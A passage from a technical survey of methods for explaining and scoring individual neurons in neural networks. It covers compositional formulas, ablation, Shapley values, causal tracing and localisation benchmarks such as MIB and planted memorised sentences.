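Generated images would also be an unfair test for formulas. Suppose a neuron fires on both bookcases and fire stations, with an AUC of 0.95 for pictures of bookcases and 0.85 for fire stations. If the generated pictures are split evenly between the two, "bookcase OR fire station" has an AUC of 0.90. Leaving out "fire station" would raise the score to 0.95, although the description would then miss half of what the neuron detects. The sanity checks showed the same bias towards narrow descriptions. When a correct concept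 lost half its labels, the AUC fell for only 53% of neurons, and the difference between averages fell for only 60%.

A fairer comparison would mark where formulas and free-text descriptions apply in a new set of ordinary images, then score both by their correlation with the neuron's activations. A person or another model would still have to decide where the free text applies, and labelling mistakes would lower its score.

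## Do neurons with a clear description matter to predictions?

A description of when a neuron fires relates the input to the neuron's activation. To attribute a prediction to the neuron, a researcher must also show how that activation affects V.

### Accuracy while a neuron is active

For each neuron, Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the inputs on which the neuron fires, and compared it with the IoU of the neuron's formula. In the image network, accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with better-fitting formulas (correlation 0.31, with formulas of up to ten concepts). In the network for natural language inference, accuracy tended to be lower for such neurons (correlation −0.60, with formulas of up to three concepts).

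They attribute the change of sign to the difference between the two sets of concepts. The image labels name things that people consider relevant to a scene, so a filter that matches them has probably learned something useful. The text formulas can mention only words, parts of speech and the overlap between sentences, which are too simple to determine whether one sentence implies another, so a neuron that such a formula describes well has probably learned a shortcut.

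This is convincing for images but less so for text. The probing sentences came from the same collection as the training sentences, where a shortcut such as "nobody" usually gives the right answer, so it isn't obvious why accuracy should be lower when a shortcut neuron fires. Firing frequency may partly explain it. Text neurons that fire often tend to have higher IoUs, and a neuron that fires on most sentence pairs can't have an accuracy far above the network's average, while one that fires only on a few easy pairs can. Firing frequency wouldn't affect the image filters, whose masks all contain 0.5% of the pixels. Comparing text neurons that fire about equally often would help test this explanation.

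Mu and Andreas measured both correlations without changing any neuron, so neither is evidence that the neurons cause the network to be right or wrong. Suppose a filter fires on bathrooms, and the network recognises 90% of bathrooms by using other filters. The network's accuracy while this filter is active is 90%, even if nothing in the network uses the filter's output.

### Output weights and hand-made inputs

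The neurons that Mu and Andreas described feed directly into the class scores, so their influence is unusually easy to calculate. The score for a class is a constant plus the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by its weight for that class. Setting a neuron to zero therefore changes the score by exactly its activation times its weight, with no later neurons to offset the change.

The weights of four text neurons match the shortcuts in their formulas:

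| Neuron | Fires mainly when | Weight for "follows" | Weight for "neutral" | Weight for "contradicts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | the hypothesis contains "nobody" | −0.117 | −0.053 | 0.047 |
| 15 | only the hypothesis mentions sitting | −0.083 | −0.059 | 0.086 |
| 133 | the hypothesis contains a word like "couch" | −0.125 | −0.024 | 0.088 |
| 99 | the sentences share most of their words | 0.043 | −0.029 | −0.021 |

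At an activation of 30, which is typical of the examples in the paper, neuron 15 adds 2.6 to the score for "contradicts" and subtracts 2.5 from the score for "follows". Together, these changes multiply the odds of "contradicts" over "follows" by about 160. This is a large effect, but the layer has 1,024 neurons, and the others may outweigh it. The outgoing weights alone would be much less informative for a neuron in an earlier layer.

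Mu and Andreas then used the formulas to write inputs that should fool the network. One premise describes three women preparing a meal, and the original hypothesis, that the ladies are cooking, follows from it. They changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which makes "neutral" the right answer. The network answered "contradicts", as one would expect from neuron 39's weights. Adding "near a couch" to another hypothesis had the same result. In two more examples, they left the misleading words in the hypothesis and edited the premise to make "neutral" the right answer. The network kept its old answer in both.

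In an image classifier, a filter that fires on water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto". Another filter contributes to "clean room" but also fires on ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room".

These tests show that a formula can help a person find a network's mistakes. They are weaker evidence about the role of individual neurons, because a change to the input affects many neurons at once. Blue water also fooled several networks that Mu and Andreas hadn't analysed, so the cause is probably a bias in the training pictures that all the networks learned. The igloo didn't fool the other networks, which fits better with a quirk of one filter. A more direct test would be to paste in the igloo, ablate the filter, and see whether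 the prediction returns to "corridor".

The paper also tests only four sentence pairs and a handful of pictures, all chosen by hand, and reports no overall success rate. When the researchers changed the size and position of the pasted object, the igloo edit worked quite consistently, but an edit meant to turn a street into a "fire escape" was less reliable.

### Overall damage and damage to one class

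Ablation tests the neuron itself. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues used it to question whether neurons with an obvious meaning are important at all. They measured each neuron's class selectivity, which compares its average activation on its favourite class (μ_max) with its average on all the others (μ_rest):

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A filter whose average activation is 9 on zebras and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers ablated neurons one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images increased. In a network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with this increase (0.095). In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective filters tended to increase the error less. This negative correlation came mostly from the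 early layers, and there was none in later layers.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons could be misleading. However, they measured selectivity for whole classes and warned that their result might not apply to neurons selective for features. For example, a filter that detects beds may fire on bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels, so it is only moderately selective for any one of them.

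Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by looking at each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 types of scene, ablating a filter that fires on beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

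These figures are consistent because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so losing 23 points on one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. None of the filters ablated in three of AlexNet's layers lowered overall accuracy by as much as a point. But in the last convolutional layer, more than half of the filters each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when ablated, and ablating a filter for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

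Looking only at the worst-affected class exaggerates the damage somewhat, because with 365 classes and 200 test images in each, some class will do badly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer, ablated the resulting directions one at a time, and again recorded the damage to the worst-affected class. Chance should exaggerate these results as well, but ablating the real filters still did more damage.

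The researchers also compared the damage from removing each filter with the filter's concept alignment, which is its highest IoU with any single label. Removing filters with higher alignment tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more to the worst-affected class. The signs in the paper look reversed because it records a drop in accuracy as a negative number. Both results can be true because removing a filter that lowered accuracy by one point on every class would do five times as much overall damage as removing the bed filter, without greatly affecting any one class.

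Alignment was a weaker guide to worst-class damage than class selectivity. Zhou and colleagues think this is because a filter for a concept such as "bed" spreads its contribution over several classes. The size of a filter's weights, which can be measured without knowing what the filter detects, was a useful guide to both kinds of damage. A clear description is therefore not the best sign that a filter is important, but it may help predict what the filter is important for.

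The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be damaged most by ablating a filter, given only the filter's IoU with each of 1,198 concepts. They trained it on filters from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on filters from two others. It chose the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of the test filters. Class selectivity predicted the right class for 38.1%, only three fewer of the 512 filters. This is some of the best evidence that a description can reveal a neuron's role, although the classifier was wrong for most filters.

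A network's training also affects the result. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout on the last convolutional layer, fewer of its filters matched a concept. Ablating its filters also did much less damage to individual classes, apparently because dropout made each filter easier to replace.

Selective neurons also had predictable roles in later experiments that silenced them in groups. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports the effects of silencing neurons selective for faces and other categories. Recognition worsened more where the silenced face neurons had been more active (correlation −0.61). Silencing the face neurons in the first five layers also reduced the sixth layer's response to faces, so similarly selective neurons in different layers appear to be connected.

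### Choosing neurons by importance or by description

Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier by how much ablating each one hurt recognition of a given class. They removed the top 20 filters for ski resorts in one test and kept only those 20 in another. In the second test, accuracy on ski resorts was 77.7%, compared with 81.4% for the intact network, but accuracy over all 365 classes fell to 2.1%.

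The other classes gave similar results. On average, removing a class's top 20 filters lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% (guessing would give 50%), while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The network therefore depends on a small part of this layer for any one class.

Bau and colleagues then counted how many classes each filter was important to, meaning it ranked among the top four filters for that class. With 365 classes and four places for each, the average filter is important to about three classes. Filters important to more classes had higher IoUs with their best label, while those important to one class or none were harder to interpret. This is consistent with the explanation from Zhou and colleagues, since things like trees and beds appear in many kinds of scene.

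In these experiments, filters were chosen for their importance and then described. The top filters for ski resorts detect things like snow and mountains, which makes sense, but nearly any outdoor object might have seemed reasonable after the fact. A harder test is to choose filters by their description alone and predict what ablating them will do.

Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of churches. They chose the 20 filters in one layer whose activations best matched the trees in the pictures. Ablating these filters reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings remained, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

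The researchers also forced 20 "door" filters to fire strongly at chosen places. Doors appeared where a building could have one, especially in place of a window, and their size and style matched the building. Doors almost never appeared in the sky or on a tree. These filters help cause doors, but their effect depends on what other filters are doing, so the label "door" only partly describes their role.

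A filter's description is easier to connect to its effect in a generator than in a classifier, because the labelled objects are in the generator's output. A filter that matches trees fires before the trees exist, so it may help produce them. In a classifier, "fires on trees" describes the input and doesn't show how the filter affects the answer. Even in a generator, the match can be incomplete. A window filter in a kitchen generator predicted large windows with 78.2% accuracy, but some pictures had windows even though the filter hadn't fired.

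### Shapley values for concepts

Shapley scores and concept labels can be combined more directly by calculating a neuron's score for a concept. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, did this for concepts at different levels of generality, from "canine" to "mammal" to "animal". The concepts came from WordNet, a database of how words are related, so the researchers didn't need anyone to mark objects in pictures by hand. Their method has three steps:

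1. Use gradients to find the positions in a hidden layer that are most relevant to a concept in each picture.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell the activations at those positions from those for other concepts and the background.
3. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to this classifier's confidence, using random coalitions of neurons.

If L_S is the classifier's confidence when only the neurons in coalition S keep their real activations, the score of neuron d is

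φ = average over positions of | average over coalitions of (L_(S ∪ {d}) − L_S) |.

The vertical bars make negative effects count as positive, so opposite effects at different positions don't cancel out. But the scores no longer add up to the classifier's performance, and they don't show whether a neuron helps or hinders.

In the image classifier VGG-19, filter 445 contributed strongly to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", although the training labels named only specific kinds of animal. Filter 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the classifier for birds also responded to car wheels. One filter can therefore score highly for several concepts, whereas Network Dissection would give it a single label.

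The most important limitation is that V is the confidence of a classifier the researchers added, so a high score means the filter carries information about animals, but not necessarily that VGG-19 uses it to recognise them. D'Souza's study of stereotypes had the same gap between an added classifier and the model's own behaviour.

Wang and colleagues trained new classifiers on the highest-scoring filters and used them to locate objects in pictures. Twenty filters chosen by Shapley score worked better than 20 chosen by classifier weights or at random. On a set of bird photographs, the top 10% of filters in a VGG-16 layer located the bird correctly in 66.6% of pictures, and the top 80% in 64.8%. In a layer of ResNet-50, the figures were 60.2% and 80.2%, which suggests that information about animals is spread over more filters there. These results don't show whether the original networks use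 this information. To test that, one could ablate the top "animal" filters in the original network and check whether it makes more mistakes about animals than about vehicles.

### Describing and scoring neurons in language models

Researchers usually describe neurons in language models with free text written by another model. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether such descriptions are informative about a neuron's causal role. They used GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL from the 2023 project by Bills and colleagues, but only the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in the original evaluation.

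To test a neuron described as firing on years, the researchers used the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year, and replaced the neuron's activation with its activation from a prompt with a different year. If the neuron alone carries the year, the answer should change to match. They found little or no sign of such effects, even for the most confident descriptions.

Some of the descriptions were inaccurate. In a separate test of 300 neurons, the neurons fired on only 64% of the examples their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons fired. The causal test is also very demanding, because other neurons may carry the same information. The results show that a description rarely identifies a neuron that controls a concept by itself, though the neuron could still contribute.

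Single neurons may also be too small to score reliably when V is broad, which makes it hard to match a neuron's description with its importance. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, importance rankings from two halves of the data agreed well only for groups of about 100 neurons (rank correlation 0.781). Individual scores couldn't replace the group scores. Ablating the whole group did damage in 90% of 50 such groups, but the separate effects of its members always added up to an apparent improvement.

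A narrower V makes the task easier. To study how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues first scored neurons with a gradient method, then looked up existing machine-written descriptions of the highest-scoring ones. They sorted 23 neurons into six groups, including "Texas", "state", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4 and recorded the model's answer.

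Five of the six groups changed the top answer in the way their descriptions suggested, while the "state" group left it unchanged. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. This is much better evidence than a description or a score alone, but the researchers chose the neurons partly because their descriptions were meaningful, and chose the multiplier separately for each group. Applying the same multipliers to other high-scoring neurons with unrelated descriptions would be a useful control.

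The description of the most important "say a capital" neuron is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. This describes the text on which the neuron fires. It was a good clue to the neuron's function, but Arora and colleagues had to change the neuron's activation to find that it pushes the model to answer with a capital instead of a state.

Another approach is to describe a neuron's output from its weights. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) separates a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights into parts, each associated with a set of words. Different inputs activate different incoming parts, but all the outgoing parts contribute whenever the neuron fires. When the researchers used a language model to decode what the weights express, removing one outgoing part suppressed its words by 87% to 90%. This tests what a neuron promotes, which is closer to its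 responsibility for a prediction than a description of when it fires, but it doesn't show how much any particular prediction depends on that neuron.

Even a description together with a large ablation effect can be misleading. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) discusses an example from the company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B correctly answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons that it had identified as a "Lion King" group, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. These results do not by themselves show that the group supplies knowledge about the film.

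Yavuz showed why this conclusion needs another control, though in a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and not with those 18 neurons. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while ablating random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the activations of the 12 neurons with those from other capital questions also did almost nothing. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so they couldn't have carried much information about any particular city. Setting them to zero removed a nearly constant signal that the model needed.

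In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step puzzles, such as naming the main character of *The Lion King* and then that character's uncle. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first question into the full puzzle made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases across three small models. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect. The content of the activations mattered more than in the first experiment, but activations from an unrelated puzzle also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption.

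Because there were only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. A description such as "the neurons for Simba" might fit either subset, so a successful intervention does not show that the model has only one such group.

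## How the scores compare with ablation-based localisation

Localisation, the search for the parts of a network that a behaviour depends on, usually relies on ablation. The effect of ablating one neuron while leaving the rest intact, called the leave-one-out effect, is one of the numbers that the neuron's Shapley value averages, so the two are easy to compare.

### The two ends of the Shapley sum

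Two of the coalition sizes that a Shapley value weights equally have only one coalition each, which therefore gets the full weight of 1/n. When all the other neurons are intact, a neuron's contribution is its leave-one-out effect. When all the others are ablated, its contribution could be called its solo effect:

solo(i) = V({i}) − V(∅).

If c(m) is again the average contribution when m other neurons are missing, then

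φᵢ = [LOO(i) + c(1) + … + c(n − 2) + solo(i)] / n.

With two neurons, a neuron's Shapley value is the average of its leave-one-out effect and its solo effect. In Inception-v3, each of these effects has a weight of 1/17,216, so if removing a filter lowers accuracy by 10 points, the leave-one-out effect adds less than 0.001 points to the filter's Shapley value. The filter gets a high score only if removing it also lowers accuracy when other filters are missing.

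A neuron's leave-one-out effect corresponds to necessity, and its solo effect corresponds to sufficiency. Suppose V is 1 if the network works and 0 if it doesn't. A neuron with a leave-one-out effect of 1 is necessary, because the otherwise intact network fails without it. A neuron with a solo effect of 1 is sufficient, because the network works with only that neuron intact.

| Neuron | Solo effect | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
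|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two interchangeable neurons | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Either of two neurons that are both needed | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Either of two that must be both present or both absent | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, in a network that needs C and at least one of A and B | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| A or B in the same network | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

The first two rows have the same Shapley value, although deleting one neuron is harmless in the first case and makes the network fail in the second. Deciding whether to delete a neuron therefore also requires its leave-one-out effect. In the last row, A is neither necessary nor sufficient, so it has no effect when added to none or all of the other neurons. The Shapley value also includes A's effect when added to only some of them, which is where A can help.

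All three measures agree if the neurons don't interact, meaning that V(S) is V(∅) plus a fixed amount wᵢ for each neuron i in S. Every marginal contribution of neuron i is then wᵢ. Neurons in the last hidden layer of a typical classifier don't interact if V is the score for one class and the baseline is zero. They do interact if V is accuracy, because whether an answer is right depends on all the class scores together.

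A neuron can interact with others even when its solo effect, leave-one-out effect and Shapley value agree. Suppose neuron A raises V by 1 when B is present and lowers it by 1 when C is present. All three measures are zero for A, but restoring A to a network that has only B raises V by 1.

The solo effect is also a very strict test of sufficiency in a layered network. An ablated filter in Inception-v3 outputs a constant, so restoring one early filter does not change the network's output while every later filter is ablated. Only filters that feed directly into the final classifier can have a nonzero solo effect. Denoising, the form of activation patching that restores a neuron in a corrupted run, is more lenient because later neurons can respond to the restored one.

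"Sufficient" means different things in different experiments. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests attention heads by setting their outputs to zero and by replacing them with averages from inputs of the opposite kind. It uses "necessity" and "sufficiency" only as names for the results of these tests, and doesn't infer that the heads form an isolated circuit. It also notes that replacement can change a model's response even when other components would have preserved it after ablation, as interchangeable neurons do.

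### Why removing the top k neurons is a poor contest

To compare attribution methods, researchers often remove the k neurons that each method ranks highest and see which removal does the most damage. Ghorbani and Zou used this test, and Dixit and colleagues checked their scores in much the same way. But the k neurons with the highest individual scores are not always the k whose removal does the most damage.

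A hypothetical network has five neurons and an accuracy of 90%. Neurons A, B and C are interchangeable, and any one of them is enough to provide their combined 60 points. D and E independently contribute 15 points each. A, B and C each have a leave-one-out effect of 0 but a Shapley value of 20. D and E each score 15 on both measures.

| Neurons removed | Damage, chosen by leave-one-out | Damage, chosen by Shapley value | Greatest possible damage |
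|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 30 | 75 | 75 |

Removing the k top-ranked neurons does more damage with the leave-one-out ranking when k is one or two, and with the Shapley ranking when k is three or four. No ranking could be best for every k, because the most damaging pair is D and E while the most damaging trio is A, B and C. A result for a single k may therefore depend more on how many copies the network has than on which method is better.

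The comparison also tests neurons with the same ablation used to define the Neuron Shapley scores, which put conductance at a disadvantage. Leave-one-out uses this ablation too, so it didn't have that disadvantage in the 2020 class experiment, but it scores the removal of one neuron at a time, while the test removes groups.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using another attribution method as the standard of truth is circular, because it measures only whether two methods agree. Zhang and Wang, for example, judged attribution patching by how well it matched exact activation patching. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 across models and tasks. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching's gradient estimate. That difference is an error if the aim is to predict the result of exact patching,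 but it doesn't show which ranking better reflects how the model works.

### Planting the answer

One solution is to put information into known neurons and see which methods can find them. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, did this with 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the training data of their language models had been collected. For each sentence:

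1. Choose 0.1% or 1% of the model's neurons at random.
2. Train only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the model has memorised the sentence, leaving all other weights unchanged.
3. Have each method name the most important neurons in every layer.
4. Count how many of the chosen neurons it found.

A second benchmark used passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training, such as poems, quotations and contact details. Nobody knows which neurons store these passages, so the researchers tested each method by setting the neurons it identified to zero. A good choice of neurons should make the model forget the target passage without affecting the others.

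They compared five methods. The first is leave-one-out, which they call Zero-Out. The second applies integrated gradients to the neurons' activations, and the third scores neurons by the size of their activations, adjusted for their outgoing weights. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, give each neuron a multiplier, then train the multipliers to preserve the memorised passage while turning off as many neurons as possible. Hard Concrete also pushes each multiplier towards 0 or 1, so that each neuron is either kept or removed.

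The results below are for GPT2-XL, which has 307,200 neurons of this kind. The planted sentences were in 0.1% of them, and each method could select 0.1% of the neurons in each layer. For the memorised passages, the researchers removed 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest. The times are for the larger Pythia-6.9B, on one graphics processor.

| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other passages | Time per passage |
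|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 57.1 points | 4.8 points | 1 minute |
| Slimming | 35.4% | 57.8 points | 6.4 points | 12 seconds |
| Leave-one-out | 14.3% | 46.1 points | 4.8 points | 8.5 hours |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% | 40.8 points | 3.4 points | 43 minutes |
| Size of activations | 7.5% | 29.5 points | 4.7 points | 0.3 seconds |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | – |

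Leave-one-out did far better than chance but much worse than the learned multipliers, and it was by far the slowest method. It did not score best on the second test, even though that test uses the same zero ablation that defines its scores. Chang and colleagues conclude that the effects of removing single neurons do not reliably predict the effect of removing many together. They think the multipliers did better because training adjusts many neurons at once.

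The ranking of the weaker methods varied more than the table suggests. In Pythia-2.8B, where 0.1% of neurons were planted and each method could select 0.5%, activation size found 52.5% of the planted neurons, integrated gradients 30.2% and leave-one-out 26.6%. With a limit of 0.1% in the smallest model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, leave-one-out found 54.1%, nearly as many as the learned multipliers.

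The planted neurons are not a perfect standard either. Some of them may contribute little after training, so a method that misses these isn't really wrong. This may partly explain why every method found a larger share when the sentence was confined to fewer neurons. In the second benchmark, removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. The method may have selected the wrong neurons, or the model may store related passages in shared neurons.

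The five methods did not include Shapley values or compositional explanations. The multipliers' success is only indirect evidence in favour of Shapley values, which also take groups of neurons into account. Training the multipliers finds a small set of neurons that is enough to preserve the passage, so it can keep one of two interchangeable neurons and turn off the other, whereas Shapley values would credit both.

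Testing Shapley values this way would be slow in a large model, because each complete random order takes as many evaluations as leave-one-out. On the same processor, 1,000 complete orders on Pythia-6.9B would take nearly a year per passage. The test would be much more practical on the smallest GPT-2, especially with truncation.

A compositional explanation would probably fail for a different reason. It describes when a neuron fires, and planting changes the neuron's outgoing weights but not its incoming ones. Apart from any effects of changes in earlier layers, the neuron fires on much the same inputs as before, so the explanation would barely change even though the neuron has a new role.

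### Does a location help with editing?

Researchers often check a proposed location by editing the model there and seeing whether its behaviour changes as expected. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines this practice. The check is more informative if editing works better at the proposed location than elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could state correctly.

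They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability this recovered. They also used a method called ROME to edit the model at various layers so that it would give a chosen false answer, and measured how much the probability of that answer rose.

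Tracing barely helped predict where editing would work. At layer 6, the usual layer for these edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

One reason may be that edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible improvement on average, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. Locating facts by setting activations to zero, instead of restoring them, didn't change the conclusion.

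They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. An edit to another layer can override what those layers contribute. Tracing may still have found the right place, because where a fact is stored and where best to change it are separate questions. The study compared whole layers and included no Shapley values or formulas, so it can't show whether scores for single neurons would be more useful.

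Location may matter more if the aim is to erase information permanently. Boglioni and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on invented personal details, such as email addresses. They divided 1,200 fictional people into six groups and allowed each group's data to change only its own random 5% of the trainable weights. They then used several existing methods to try to make the models forget the people in three of the groups.

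None of the methods concentrated its changes on the right weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score for email addresses in the smaller model was 0.515, even though the method that achieved it was very good at stopping the model from giving the addresses. A simple method that was given the correct weights scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, the model edited with that method revealed the fewest of the email addresses it was supposed to have forgotten. For numerical details, such as phone numbers, it was no more secure than the model edited with the best of the methods that weren't given the correct weights.

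So an edit in the wrong place can change what a model outputs and still leave the information recoverable. But the researchers forced these models to store information in known places, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally. Their planted weights are also unsuitable for testing neuron scores, because choosing 5% of the weights at random gives almost every neuron about the same share, and no neuron is clearly the right answer.

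### A common benchmark for circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares ways of finding circuits. A circuit here is a set of components, such as attention heads and blocks of neurons, and the connections between them that a model uses for a task. The tasks include the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

The benchmark keeps a method's highest-scoring connections and replaces the others' activations with values from a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with different names. If m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

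f = [m(circuit) − m(∅)] / [m(full model) − m(∅)].

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit's output favours the right answer as strongly as the full model's does. The researchers measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of k. They then calculate two scores. The first is the area under the curve of f, which is higher when the circuit contains components that help with the task. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is ideally 0 and measures how closely the circuit matches the full model, including the parts that make the model worse at the task.

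They also trained a small model to solve the Mary-and-John task using a circuit they had designed, so they could check directly whether a method ranked the true connections above the others. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Mary-and-John, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Mary-and-John, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
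|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual baseline | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, mean baseline | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with gradients at several points | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching did much worse on the known circuit than its own gradient approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they used fewer examples for it, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change together. These reasons may explain its poor result on Qwen-2.5, but they don't fully explain a score of 0.28, because missing information should move the score towards 0.5, not far below it. Perhaps many true connections had negative effects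 and were therefore ranked last. Whatever the cause, exact patching is not a reliable standard for judging other methods, even if it accurately measures the effect of each patch.

The two rows with different baselines show how much a test can favour methods that resemble it. In GPT-2, the counterfactual baseline did far better than the mean baseline, 0.03 against 0.29. The test also uses counterfactual values, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected this advantage. On the known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on any ablation, the mean baseline did slightly better. This is only one small model, but a Shapley score calculated and tested with the same mean ablation may have a similar advantage.

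The benchmark's other methods included information flow routes, which are based on the similarity between one component's output and another's input. None used Shapley values or logical formulas.

The same was true of a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of several gradient methods and a learned mask. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, this gave an area under the curve of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the best single gradient method. An area above 1 means that the circuits preferred the right answer more strongly than the full model did, so a circuit can do a task well without describing the model faithfully.

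Another team noticed that some connections helped in one sample of the data and did harm in another, and removed these from its rankings. Instead of taking the highest scores, it also used integer linear programming, which chooses a whole set at once under given constraints. The competition accepted a separate circuit for each size, so the best small circuit didn't have to be part of the best large one. This avoids the problem in the five-neuron example, where no single ranking gave the best set at every k. The gains were uneven, and on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 the team's circuits were further from the full model (0.45) than those found by ordinary attribution patching (0.09).

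### Choosing a method

None of these benchmarks tested Shapley values, compositional formulas or regression on group ablations. COAR, the main regression method, beat leave-one-out in a test that used COAR's own kind of ablation. The evidence for Shapley values also comes mostly from ablation. The obvious next experiment is to plant information in known neurons of a small model, including some pairs of interchangeable neurons, and run all the methods on that model.

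Until then, the choice depends mainly on the question and the available computing time. In the table, n is the number of neurons, and an evaluation means measuring V once.

| Method | Question answered | Cost | Main failure | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | What happens if this neuron alone is removed? | n + 1 evaluations | Misses neurons with spare copies, and self-repair can hide a direct contribution | Deciding whether one particular neuron can go |
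| Shapley value | What is this neuron's share of the total, averaged over all amounts of damage? | Up to n evaluations per random order, often for thousands of orders | Gives the same score to very different roles, and can be dominated by badly damaged networks | Dividing a total among neurons, or shortlisting groups to remove or protect |
| Regression on group ablations | How does this neuron affect the output when a certain share of the others is missing? | Tens of thousands of runs per prediction | Separate scores can't represent interactions, and predictions get worse for other amounts of damage | Predicting the effect of removing a chosen group |
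| Gradients | How does V respond to changes in this neuron's activation? | One backward pass for all neurons, or several along a path | A single gradient can be badly wrong for large changes, and V has to be smooth | Screening very large numbers of neurons before checking the best candidates |
| Compositional formula | On which inputs does this neuron fire? | One pass over a labelled dataset, then from about two minutes to over an hour of searching per neuron | Doesn't measure any effect on V, and depends on the available labels | Describing a neuron that another method has found to be important |
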